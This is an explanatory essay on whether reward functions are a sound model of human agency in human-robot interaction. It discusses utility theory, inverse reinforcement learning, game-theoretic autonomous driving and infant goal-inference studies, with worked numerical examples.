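# Are reward functions a sound way to represent human agency in human-robot interaction?

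## What does it mean to represent a person by a reward function?

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working beside people or on their behalf, such as a car that shares the road with human drivers, an arm that hands over parts on an assembly line, or a kitchen robot. Such a machine needs to anticipate the people around it, and often to find out what they would like it to do. A common method for both is to model each person as acting to maximise a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and each action the person might take in it. Engineers had long described robots in these terms before they described people this way.

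Whether a reward function is a sound way to represent human agency depends on what we need the representation to do. Agency here means the capacity to act for one's own purposes, and so to respond to what others do in light of those purposes.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a person carries a full mug of tea across a kitchen while a robot unloads the dishwasher in the middle of the floor. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where the person and the robot are and how full the mug is. An action is what the person does at one moment, such as stepping forward or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always walk round the robot" and "walk round the robot nine times in ten" are both policies.

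Suppose a modeller awards 10 points for setting the mug on the table, takes off 1 for every second the trip lasts, and takes off 5 for brushing past the robot. The direct route takes four seconds and brushes past the robot, so its total reward is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. The longer route takes seven seconds and stays clear, so its total is 10 − 7 = 3. A person who maximises total reward takes the longer route. If the penalty for brushing past were 2 instead of 5, the direct route would total 4, and the same person would take it. The person never actually receives these points; the modeller uses them to represent how much the person cares about speed relative to distance from the robot.

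Robotics models often represent a person's reward as a weighted sum of features. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a driver whose reward had five features: distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control, and staying on the road. They tuned the weights until the driving looked natural. So when roboticists report that a robot has learned a person's reward, they often mean only that it has estimated a handful of weights on features that an engineer chose beforehand.

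The word "reward" itself causes trouble. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, complain that AI researchers use it sometimes for how desirable a state is in itself, sometimes for a biological signal that drives learning, and sometimes just to mark out a goal. It helps to keep four things apart. A reward function scores each state and action. A utility function scores a whole outcome or course of events, and is the more general of the two. The usual link between them is an assumption, that the utility of a course of events equals the sum of the rewards along the way:

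U(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) = R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s and a are the state and action at each of T steps. (A kept promise fits this badly unless the state includes a record of the promise.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. A choice is an act, and people can choose something other than what they like best. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest called Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only her refusal would conclude that Erna would rather have nothing than an apple.

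### How economists got from preferences to numbers

The practice of describing people by a number they maximise comes from economics. Economists once thought of this number, which they called utility, as a quantity of pleasure. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. A ranking can still be written as numbers, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options, but only their order matters, so 100, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 3, 2, 1.

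John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recovered more than the order in 1944 by looking at preferences between gambles. Say that a person ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. Give coffee the value 1 and water the value 0, then look for the gamble between coffee and water that the person finds exactly as good as tea for certain. If it is a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of water, tea gets 0.7. Their theorem covers anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

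- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The rankings never run in a circle.
- Whenever one option ranks between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

For such a person, there is a utility function whose expected value (the average, weighted by probability) is always higher for the gamble they prefer. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

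The theorem starts with a person's preferences and uses numbers to describe them, so it does not require anyone to calculate, or to feel pleasure in proportion to the number. A person whose preferences break the theorem's conditions has no such function, and the theorem does not show how many people this applies to.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. Economists call these revealed preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow Samuelson in dispensing with the mind altogether, but the practice of inferring preferences from choices remained. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a reward function from observed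 behaviour, applies roughly the same practice to sequences of actions.

Philosophers still disagree about what such an inference finds. Behaviourists hold that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind, which produces choices only in combination with beliefs. The person with the tea may go the long way because they dislike the robot, or because they mistakenly believe the floor beside it is wet. A robot that could predict every choice a person would ever make would have nothing left to learn about that person's preferences if the behaviourists are right, but could still be wrong about what the person wants if the mentalists are right. Anyone who wants a robot to help people, and not just keep out of their way, seems to need something closer to the mentalist view, because people often need help where their actions fall short of what they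 want.

### Interaction as a game for two players

So far the robot in the kitchen might as well be furniture. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the standard way to bring it in, which is to treat the encounter as a game between two players. "Game" has its mathematical sense: what is best for each player depends on what the other does. The two reward functions are

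r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot, and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person.

Here x is the joint state of the world, the robot and the person; u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's actions; and θ_R and θ_H are the parameters of their reward functions, such as feature weights. Each player's total reward is the sum of its rewards over the steps of the encounter. Each reward function depends on both players' actions. If the robot opens the dishwasher door, it blocks the direct route to the table, and if the person stops to sip the tea, the robot cannot reach the cupboard. Neither player necessarily knows the other's parameters. The robot cannot directly observe how much the person minds closeness, and the person cannot tell whether the robot will stop.

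The players may have identical rewards, as when both are laying the same table, or partly opposed ones, as when two drivers head for the same gap in traffic, so they are not necessarily rivals.

Dragan does not suggest that people solve the game. An exact solution is impractical to compute. When the two rewards differ, the game also has many equilibria (pairs of plans that neither player could improve on alone), and the robot could not be sure which one the person had in mind. Dragan concedes that even without these two problems, the game would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions. Robots therefore use simpler models. A robot may assume that the person shares its reward and plans perfectly, and then replan each time the person departs from the plan. Or it may assume that the person looks only one step ahead, or that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the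 best response to it.

These substitutes share a reward function but differ in how they assume a person gets from reward to action. A reward function therefore can't predict behavior without a human model, which is the assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. Much of the dispute over reward functions is really about that link.

### Prediction and learning

Robots use a person's reward to infer the person's goals and preferences and to predict what the person will do. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) opens with both uses. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the tools for the first use inverse models, which infer wants and beliefs from behaviour, and the tools for the second forward models, which predict behaviour from wants and beliefs.

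The kitchen example shows how closely prediction and learning are related. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses about the person with the tea: wary (a penalty of 5 for closeness) or relaxed (a penalty of 2). Its human model allows for some inconsistency, so a wary person takes the long way 90 per cent of the time and a relaxed one 20 per cent. To predict, the robot averages over the hypotheses and gets a 55 per cent chance that the person takes the long way. To learn, it observes the person's choice and applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. If the person takes the long way, the probability of "wary" rises from 50 to about 82 per cent, because that hypothesis contributed 45 of the 55 percentage points. The next prediction then rises to about 77 per cent. In symbols, if b(θ) is the probability that the robot gives to parameters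 θ, the prediction is the sum over θ of b(θ) × P(behaviour | θ), and the revised b(θ) is proportional to that same product. The 90 and 20 per cent figures depend on the assumed human model. The usual choice in robotics is noisy rationality, in which the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × utility), so better options are more likely.

How the robot uses the inferred θ depends on its job. A car predicting whether another driver will brake can use any θ that gives the right forecast. Dragan argues that a robot whose job is to help should optimise what the person wants rather than a function that a designer fixed in advance, because designers are bad at writing down what they want. The inferred θ then becomes the robot's goal, so an error that was harmless in forecasting becomes an error about what the robot should do.

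### Three standards of soundness

It follows that "sound" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Prediction is the easiest standard to test. A model meets it if it gives the right probabilities for what people do. Ho and Griffiths ask for accuracy in a given setting and also for generalisability, meaning the model still works in settings where nobody has collected data. A robot's success at its task is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems. In an early version of their driving study, Swamy and colleagues had a robot try to get a human driver to move out of its way. They found that most wrong predictions still produced the right plan, since in most of them the human still moved over.

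Recovery of wants is a harder standard, which requires the inferred reward to match what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at predicting signals we can observe but less useful for getting unobserved quantities right. A person's reward function is unobserved, so researchers can't compare the inferred reward with it directly. Bobu and colleagues could make that comparison in simulation, where they wrote the true reward themselves, but not when people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm. With real people, the check has to come from something other than the behaviour used for the inference, such as what they say on reflection or what they later regret.

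The remaining standard is whether a reward function gives an adequate account of agency. Swamy and colleagues write that humans, "unlike objects in the world, have agency", and that a robot should therefore model them with a theory of mind, a set of assumptions about how another agent decides. Their study assumes that the person optimises a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set a stricter standard. People see themselves as acting for reasons, and a preference records only that one option beats another, not why. For example, two people might both walk round a kitchen robot, one because she fears a collision and the other because he doesn't want to hold up its work. The same penalty for closeness fits both, but if they learn that the robot is in no hurry, only the second has a reason to change route. A defender of reward functions can reply that the model merely lacks a feature for "holding up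 the robot". Adding one is often the right fix, but someone has to understand the person's reason first.

A model can predict people's behaviour well and still fail to recover what they want, and online media are a clear example. The 2022 paper *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* presents a mathematical model of a platform that tries to maximise its users' utility but can observe only their engagement, while the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want. In the model, users can spend long sessions on the platform and get very little from them, and changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

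The same thing could happen at home. Suppose a robot sets out a snack every evening, and its owner, who is trying to give up biscuits, eats them whenever they are within reach. After a month the robot's forecasts are perfect, and a reward function with a large weight on biscuits fits every observation, but it misrepresents what the owner wants. This does no harm if the robot uses the forecast only to keep its arm clear of the owner's hand. If it treats the inferred reward as its instructions, however, it keeps the plate full, and further data confirm the forecast without exposing the error. The robot could not solve this by assuming that people always want less of what they reach for. In the platform model, some changes in content that increase engagement leave users worse off, and others leave them better off.

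## Why credit people with rewards instead of treating them as moving obstacles?

A robot can try to predict people without crediting them with wants at all. It can project each person's path forward from their current speed and direction, and then plan a route that stays clear. Roboticists who favour reward functions think this leaves out something important about people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

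1. People, unlike objects, act for purposes.
2. A person's purposes explain how that person will respond to what a robot does.
3. A reward function states a person's purposes compactly.
4. So a robot should model the people around it by reward functions.

This argument is a reconstruction, but its parts appear in roboticists' own writing. The first premise, that humans have agency, comes from Swamy and colleagues. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) calls people "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies" and complains that engineers usually treat them as disturbances. Dragan draws a parallel with physics, saying that robots already plan with a theory of how objects move and will also need a theory of mind around people.

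The third premise is that a reward function describes a person more compactly than a policy does. A policy for a human driver would have to specify the driver's action for every arrangement of cars on the road. If the robot has a human model that turns reward weights into actions, it can predict the driver's action in all of those arrangements, including ones nobody has recorded, from a few weights on features such as speed and distance. Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows only if no alternative works as well.

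### Merging on to a highway

The best-known example is a self-driving car that needs to merge into a lane where a human driver is coming up alongside. If the car treats the driver as a moving obstacle, it predicts that the driver will keep the same speed whatever the car does. It therefore predicts a crash if it moves over, so it holds back. In light traffic it merges behind the driver, but in dense traffic there is no room there either, and the car waits forever. Dragan mentions cars that never merge, and others that get stuck at four-way stops, as typical results of planning this way.

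Most drivers would slow down, which the prediction leaves out. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that takes this into account. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the driver's reward is −2 for braking, because of the lost time, and −20 for keeping up speed while the car moves over, because of the near miss. The car's reward is 5 for merging ahead if the driver brakes, −50 for merging ahead if the driver doesn't, and 1 for dropping in behind. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts constant speed, so it expects −50 from merging ahead and drops in behind. A car that credits the driver with rewards predicts that the driver will brake if it moves over, because −2 is better than −20. It therefore expects 5 from merging ahead, and does so.

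In general form, the driver's best response to the car's plan is

u_H\*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

and the car's own plan is

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H\*(x₀, u_R)).

Here x₀ is the current state of the road, u_R and u_H are the car's and the driver's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards over that time. The second line contains the first because the car has to compute how the driver would respond to each plan before it can score that plan. The car carries out only the first action of the best plan, then observes the road again and replans.

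To search among plans, the car also needs to know how the driver's response would shift if it changed its plan slightly. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to the driver's own action is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

In the simplest case, let m be how far the car nudges over and b how hard the driver brakes, and suppose the driver's reward is R_H = −ab² + cmb. Here a measures how much the driver dislikes braking, and c measures how much a nudge adds to the value of braking. The driver's best choice is b = cm/(2a), so each extra unit of nudge produces c/(2a) more braking. If c is zero, the driver doesn't respond to the nudge, as the obstacle model assumes.

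This model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed, so the driver has to know the plan. Sadigh defends this by arguing that over a short horizon, people can extrapolate what a car is about to do. Swamy and colleagues use the same model but say it requires the human to read the robot's mind.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their car on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator that showed the road from above. The researchers had already estimated a single reward function for all drivers from demonstrations in the simulator. They then gave the car extra reward for affecting the driver in a particular way. When rewarded for slowing the driver down, the car merged in front, and drivers went significantly slower than in the control condition. When rewarded for making the driver move sideways, the car straddled two lanes, and drivers went around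 it on the intended side. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went first. The drivers' speeds changed in the planned direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly.

This is decent evidence that a reward can predict how drivers respond to a car, at least for one driver at a time in a simple simulator. It is weaker evidence against the obstacle model than Dragan's summary suggests. The summary describes the baseline as a car that treats people as obstacles, but in Sadigh's fuller account the control car only lacked the extra reward for affecting the driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) makes the direct comparison, and reports that a car that accounted for the driver's response when planning was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving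 obstacle.

The effect may also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people interacted repeatedly with cars of this general kind, which use game theory to influence drivers. The cars influenced people as planned at first, but by the final interaction people passed them significantly more often. Online participants had learned to ignore the cars' manoeuvres, while in-person participants had learned to anticipate and avoid them. The in-person drivers had already practised to an expert level without autonomous cars, so improved driving skill is an unlikely explanation.

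Presumably these drivers' goals had barely changed by the end, but they had learned how the car behaves. That supports the first two premises fairly well, since an obstacle would not have learned anything. But the best-response model leaves this learning out. It assumes the driver takes the car's plan as fixed, and a driver who has worked out that the car will back off if nobody brakes no longer does. The forecast could therefore be wrong even if the reward is right, because the error is in the human model.

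A model can also treat drivers as responsive without representing what they want. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) fitted a linear rule to driving-simulator data, giving the driver's behaviour as a function of the autonomous car's. The rule captured how drivers accelerated, and it differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield, or reacted to the driver. So the failure of the obstacle model does not by itself establish the third premise. The merging car needs to predict that the driver will brake, and it might do so just as well with a rule learned directly from braking data as with a reward. Experiments have to determine which does better, and with how much data.

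### Guessing where a teammate is heading

On the road, the car and the driver have different goals. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) studied a person and a robot working on a shared task. They recruited 234 people online and analysed the results of 196, after excluding those who failed attention checks or were affected by an error in the experiment. Each participant controlled a cartoon figure that worked with a cartoon robot to visit five or six locations as fast as possible. Either could handle some locations alone, while others needed both at once. The task was a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places, but with two salesmen who couldn't talk to each other.

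Every participant worked with three robots:

- The fixed robot computed the best joint plan at the start and stuck to its own part of it, unless the plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot computed a new joint plan each time the person reached a location.
- The predictive robot worked out where the person was going while they were still on the way, and replanned at once.

For half the participants, the predictive robot was given the person's destination. For the other half, it had to infer the destination from the person's movement. It assumed that the person was noisily rational and valued positions more the closer they were to the destination, and it updated the probability of each destination after every step. The person's path first curved to one side, which made the early steps misleading, and the robot's inference was wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

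Even so, the inference helped. Teams with the reactive robot finished about half a second sooner than teams with the fixed one. The robot that inferred the destination saved a further 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.69 seconds for the robot that was given it. People also rated the robots on a seven-point scale that averaged questions about qualities such as trust and fluency. They rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one. Their preference for the predictive robots grew with experience.

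Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the inferring robot completed slightly more of the one-person locations than the robot that knew the destination. They suspect the inferring robot sometimes guessed wrong and went to do a different task.

The robots also planned as if the person would follow the best possible joint plan from each moment on, which people do not do. Liu and colleagues think this assumption did little harm because whenever the person departed from the plan, the robot made a new one from wherever the two of them had ended up. Replanning also helps the merging car, because a robot that corrects itself several times a second can work with a fairly poor model of the person.

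I think a defender of reward functions would have to admit that the study provides less evidence about rewards than its headline result suggests, because all three robots credited the person with the same one. Even the fixed robot started from a plan in which the person minimised the team's time. The robots differed in how soon they took account of what the person actually did. They also didn't need to discover what the participants wanted, because the experimenters had told participants to finish quickly and paid them a small bonus for near-optimal times. The only unknown was which location came next, so "purpose" here means little more than "destination". The study shows that predicting a teammate's next move helps a robot, and that a crude assumption of purposeful movement is good enough to make that prediction.

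### How people read one another

Another reason to credit people with rewards is that they seem to use something like the same model on each other from a very early age. In experiments dating back to 1995, the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed infants an animated ball that jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The ball then either made the same jump, which was no longer necessary, or went straight to its goal. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, and they looked longer at the jump, even though they had never seen the straight path before.

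Gergely and Csibra explained this by what they call the teleological stance. On their account, an infant assumes that an action is an efficient way to reach a goal within the constraints of the surroundings, and so can infer the action, the goal or the constraints from the other two. The infant doesn't need a concept of beliefs or other mental states to do this.

One simpler explanation is that infants have only learned that things go straight when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested infants with two curved paths, which this rule could not distinguish. Twenty six-month-olds watched a red ball with eyes and a smile leap over barriers of various heights, always clearing them by the same margin. Then a much lower barrier fell in its way, and the ball made either a low hop or one of its earlier high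 leaps. The infants looked at the high leap for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low hop for 11.4, even though the high leap was the familiar one. In a further experiment, infants also expected the low hop from a ball that had previously been leaping with nothing in its way, so they were not just assuming that an efficient ball would stay efficient.

Infants may even care more about whether an action is efficient than whether it is anatomically possible. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, describes a study in which six- to eight-month-olds saw a person reach for a partly blocked object. They looked longer when the person moved other things aside unnecessarily than when the person's arm bent around the obstruction in an impossible way. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that infants are sensitive to irrational action at four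 months, but leaves open whether this sensitivity is innate or learned from watching many sensible actions.

Adults' judgements allow a more exact test. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer each other's goals by running a model of planning backwards, from the actions someone has taken to the goals that would explain them. Their participants watched a figure move through a simple maze containing several possible goals. In the model, the figure receives a penalty of 1 for a step north, south, east or west and √2 for a diagonal step, because it is longer. Standing still also carries a penalty of 1, and the penalties stop at the goal. The figure usually takes the path with the lowest total penalty, and the rationality coefficient β sets how consistently it does so. The model then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability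 of each goal after every step.

Baker and colleagues asked people to judge the figure's goal while it was still moving in one experiment, to judge it in retrospect in another, and to predict what the figure would do next in a third. They compared these judgements with several versions of the model, which differed in the goals they allowed: one fixed goal, goals that can change along the way, or a final goal with an errand before it. The differences matter in cases like the paper's opening example, in which a woman stops in the street, turns, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The researchers report that the models predicted people's judgements "with surprising quantitative accuracy". People seemed to assume different kinds of goal in different situations.

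However, this evidence shows only that observers expect people to act efficiently, and a robot needs to know whether they do. Swamy and colleagues make the related point that even if humans use a theory of mind on each other, it is not clear that robots should. A defender could reply that people get on tolerably well by assuming that others act efficiently, which would be odd if the assumption were badly wrong about everyday behaviour. The defender could add that if people expect efficient action, a robot that plans on the same assumption may do what its human partner expects. This is one of the explanations Liu and colleagues offer for why their predictive robot worked so well.

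The infants in these experiments watched a ball and the adults watched a shape in a maze, and neither object had any purposes. Baker and colleagues note that such displays give adults a strong impression of a mind at work, even when the experimenter has told them not to interpret the displays that way. If people so readily see purposes where there are none, a model that reproduces their judgements can't distinguish agents from other things.

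### The thermostat

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees receives a reward each minute equal to minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, which is about the best it can do by that standard. It even responds to what people do, since the heating comes on if someone opens a window and the room cools. Under the reward model, the thermostat is a rather successful agent, but hardly anyone thinks it is an agent at all.

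A driver modeled with a reward function can still behave like a moving obstacle on the highway. If the driver loses points for any change of speed and cares about nothing else, the best policy is to keep a constant speed whatever the other car does, exactly as the obstacle model predicts. So the contrast between crediting people with rewards and treating them as obstacles isn't quite the right one. The car gets into the next lane by using a model in which the driver's action depends on the car's, and a reward function may or may not include this dependence.

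A defender can fairly reply that the argument depends only on people having purposes and rewards expressing them, not on everything with a reward being a person. That saves the argument from contradiction. But part of its appeal was the idea that a robot treats people as agents by modeling them with rewards, and this is true only if rewards mark some difference between a driver and a thermostat.

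The better reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Baker and colleagues set out to make mathematically precise. Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The strategy is justified by its predictions. It adds very little for a thermostat, because the rule "on below 20, off above" is just as accurate and shorter. It seems to be much more useful for a driver. Sadigh and colleagues estimated one reward for drivers in general, and it correctly predicted the direction of a driver's response to a car cutting in, a car straddling two lanes and a car backing away from an intersection. A list of separate rules for those situations would not predict how drivers respond in a new one.

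This is a good reply, and probably the right way to defend reward functions in robotics, but it leaves only a small role for the first premise, that people really are agents. If prediction is the justification, that premise is a reason to try a reward model on people, but the model still has to beat its rivals in each application. If a black-box model that assumes nothing about purposes predicted people better, a robot's designers would have no reason left to prefer the reward model.

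The reply also leaves agency unexplained without an account of what makes a purpose one's own. If the householder turns the dial from 20 to 15, the thermostat keeps the room at 15 instead, because the purpose was always the householder's. People can also take on other people's goals, but they can ask why or refuse. A list of feature weights does not show whether the weights are the person's own in this sense.

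One of Sadigh's later experiments shows that a reward can predict people's behaviour without describing what they want. An autonomous car had to estimate whether a driver was attentive or distracted, so it nudged towards the driver's lane or braked slightly, then measured the reaction. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. To represent a distracted driver, Sadigh took the reward of an attentive one and lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. This worked reasonably well. The car's estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones.

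Drivers looking at their phones mind crashing as much as anyone else, but they haven't seen the other car. Lowering the weight their reward function puts on avoiding collisions correctly predicts that they won't brake, but it represents inattention as a preference. The two explanations may predict the same behavior as long as the other car only nudges and watches. If it sounds its horn, however, a driver who had merely failed to notice it would brake, while a driver who didn't care about collisions would not.

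## How does a robot work out a reward from what a person does?

The cars in the merging experiments needed a reward function for human drivers, which the researchers had estimated from demonstrations in a simulator using inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a computer starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is a sensible choice, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the reward function and looks for a policy that earns a large total reward.

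In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A machine could learn a skill well from a reward function that describes its teacher inaccurately, so success at the first use doesn't guarantee success at the second. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, define the problem as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which seems closer to the second use.

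### From a few trips to a set of weights

The person carrying tea past the robot in the kitchen can take the direct route, which takes four seconds and brushes past the robot, or the long way, which takes seven seconds and stays clear of it. This time the robot doesn't know how much the person minds walking or brushing past it. Let w be the penalty for each second of walking and c the penalty for brushing past.

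The person takes the long way. If they maximise total reward, the three extra seconds can't be worse for them than brushing past the robot, so c ≥ 3w. On another day, the long way takes eight extra seconds and the person goes direct, so c ≤ 8w. From these two trips, the robot can conclude that brushing past it is as bad for the person as between three and eight seconds of walking.

Both inequalities also hold when c = 0 and w = 0. A person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one route to another, so every route is optimal for them. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for this problem, in which many reward functions, some of them absurd, fit the same behaviour. They choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

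That rules out the zeros, but the answer can still be odd. After the first trip alone, the margin is c − 3w. If each weight can be anything from 0 to 10, the margin is widest at c = 10 and w = 0. The robot would infer that the person hates being near it and doesn't mind how long the walk takes, even though the trip gave it no reason to believe the second part.

Human inconsistency causes more trouble. Suppose that on a third day the long way takes ten extra seconds and the person takes it anyway, perhaps because they are distracted. Now c has to be at least 10w and at most 8w, which is possible only if both are zero, so the robot loses everything it had learned.

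### Matching averages instead of single trips

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way for a robot to imitate a person without determining the weights in the person's reward function. In the kitchen, the robot would record how many seconds the person's trips take on average and how often the person brushes past it. Since the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a robot that matches the averages earns the same average reward as the person, whatever weights the person uses. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm comes close to the person's average reward, even though it may never recover the person's reward function.

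This is useful for imitation, but less so for a robot that has to help somewhere new. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that two reward functions can both fit everything a demonstrator did and still lead to different actions in situations the demonstrator never met.

Many policies also share the same averages. A person who brushes past the robot on half of their trips might choose at random each time, or alternate, or be careful only in the mornings. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the matter with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the evidence. In the kitchen, that means assuming the person chooses at random each time, because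 the other two patterns would add something the averages don't show. The general result is

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z.

Here f lists the path's feature totals, such as its duration in seconds and its number of brushes with the robot, and θ lists the weights, so θ · f is the path's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7.

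To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess and calculates the averages it would predict for a person with those weights. It compares these with the person's actual averages and adjusts the weights. If the person brushes past the robot less often than predicted, the computer raises the penalty for brushing past. It repeats this until the averages match. The absent-minded trip no longer prevents the computer from finding weights that fit, because this model treats the trip as unlikely rather than impossible.

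Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded their positions over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and estimated one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips. They then used the model to predict the most likely route for each remaining trip from its start and end points. Across those trips, the predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

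The learned reward predicted better, but most of its success came from an easily guessed fact about taxi drivers. The test also gives little evidence about whether the model recovered what drivers want. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress and fuel, among other things, but the model could assign weights only to roads and turns. If drivers avoid left turns, the model can learn a penalty for left turns without showing whether they do so out of fear or impatience.

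The formula also doesn't specify what the person is choosing between. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. If drivers choose among whole routes, each route has a probability of one third. If they choose at each junction, based on the best route onward from there, the first route has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. On the taxi data, the junction-by-junction model matched 77.3 per cent of the distance, slightly less than the whole-route model.

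The whole-path version also goes wrong when chance affects what happens next. It maximises the entropy of entire paths, which includes randomness in outcomes, so the modelled person leans towards risky actions. Gleave and Toyer explain the now-popular fix, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

### A worked example: tea or coffee

Ziebart's formula is a case of noisy rationality, which in full is

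P(choice | θ) = exp(β × U(choice; θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(option; θ)).

U is the utility of an option to a person whose wants are described by θ. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options the person had. If the rationality coefficient β is 0, all options are equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one.

Once a robot has seen a choice, it applies Bayes' rule:

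b′(θ) = b(θ) × P(choice | θ) / Σ b(θ′) × P(choice | θ′).

Here b(θ) is the probability of θ before the choice, b′(θ) is the probability after it, and the sum is over every hypothesis θ′. Dragan notes that applying the rule to a complete sequence of actions amounts to a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose tea is within reach and coffee is at the far end of the kitchen, and walking there reduces the reward by 1. A tea lover values tea at 2 and coffee at 0, and a coffee lover does the reverse. The robot assigns equal probability to the two types and sets β = 1. A tea lover gets 2 from taking tea and 0 − 1 = −1 from fetching coffee, so they take tea with probability e² / (e² + e⁻¹) = 7.39 / 7.76, or about 95 per cent. A coffee lover gets 0 from tea and 2 − 1 = 1 from coffee, so they fetch coffee with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73 per cent.

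| | Takes tea | Fetches coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | utility 2, probability 95% | utility −1, probability 5% |
| Coffee lover | utility 0, probability 27% | utility 1, probability 73% |

If the person fetches coffee, the probability that they are a coffee lover rises from 50 per cent to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047), or about 94 per cent. If they take tea instead, the probability that they are a tea lover rises only to 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269), or about 78 per cent.

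The robot learns more when someone fetches coffee than when they take tea, because the walk gives everyone the same reason to take tea. Over a quarter of coffee lovers settle for the nearer drink, so taking tea is weak evidence of loving it. Hardly any tea lovers would walk across the kitchen for coffee. If both drinks were within reach, either choice would make the robot 88 per cent sure which one the person prefers. If the walk reduced the reward by 3, fetching coffee would make the robot 98 per cent sure the person prefers coffee, but taking tea would make it only 58 per cent sure they prefer tea, because most coffee lovers would take tea too.

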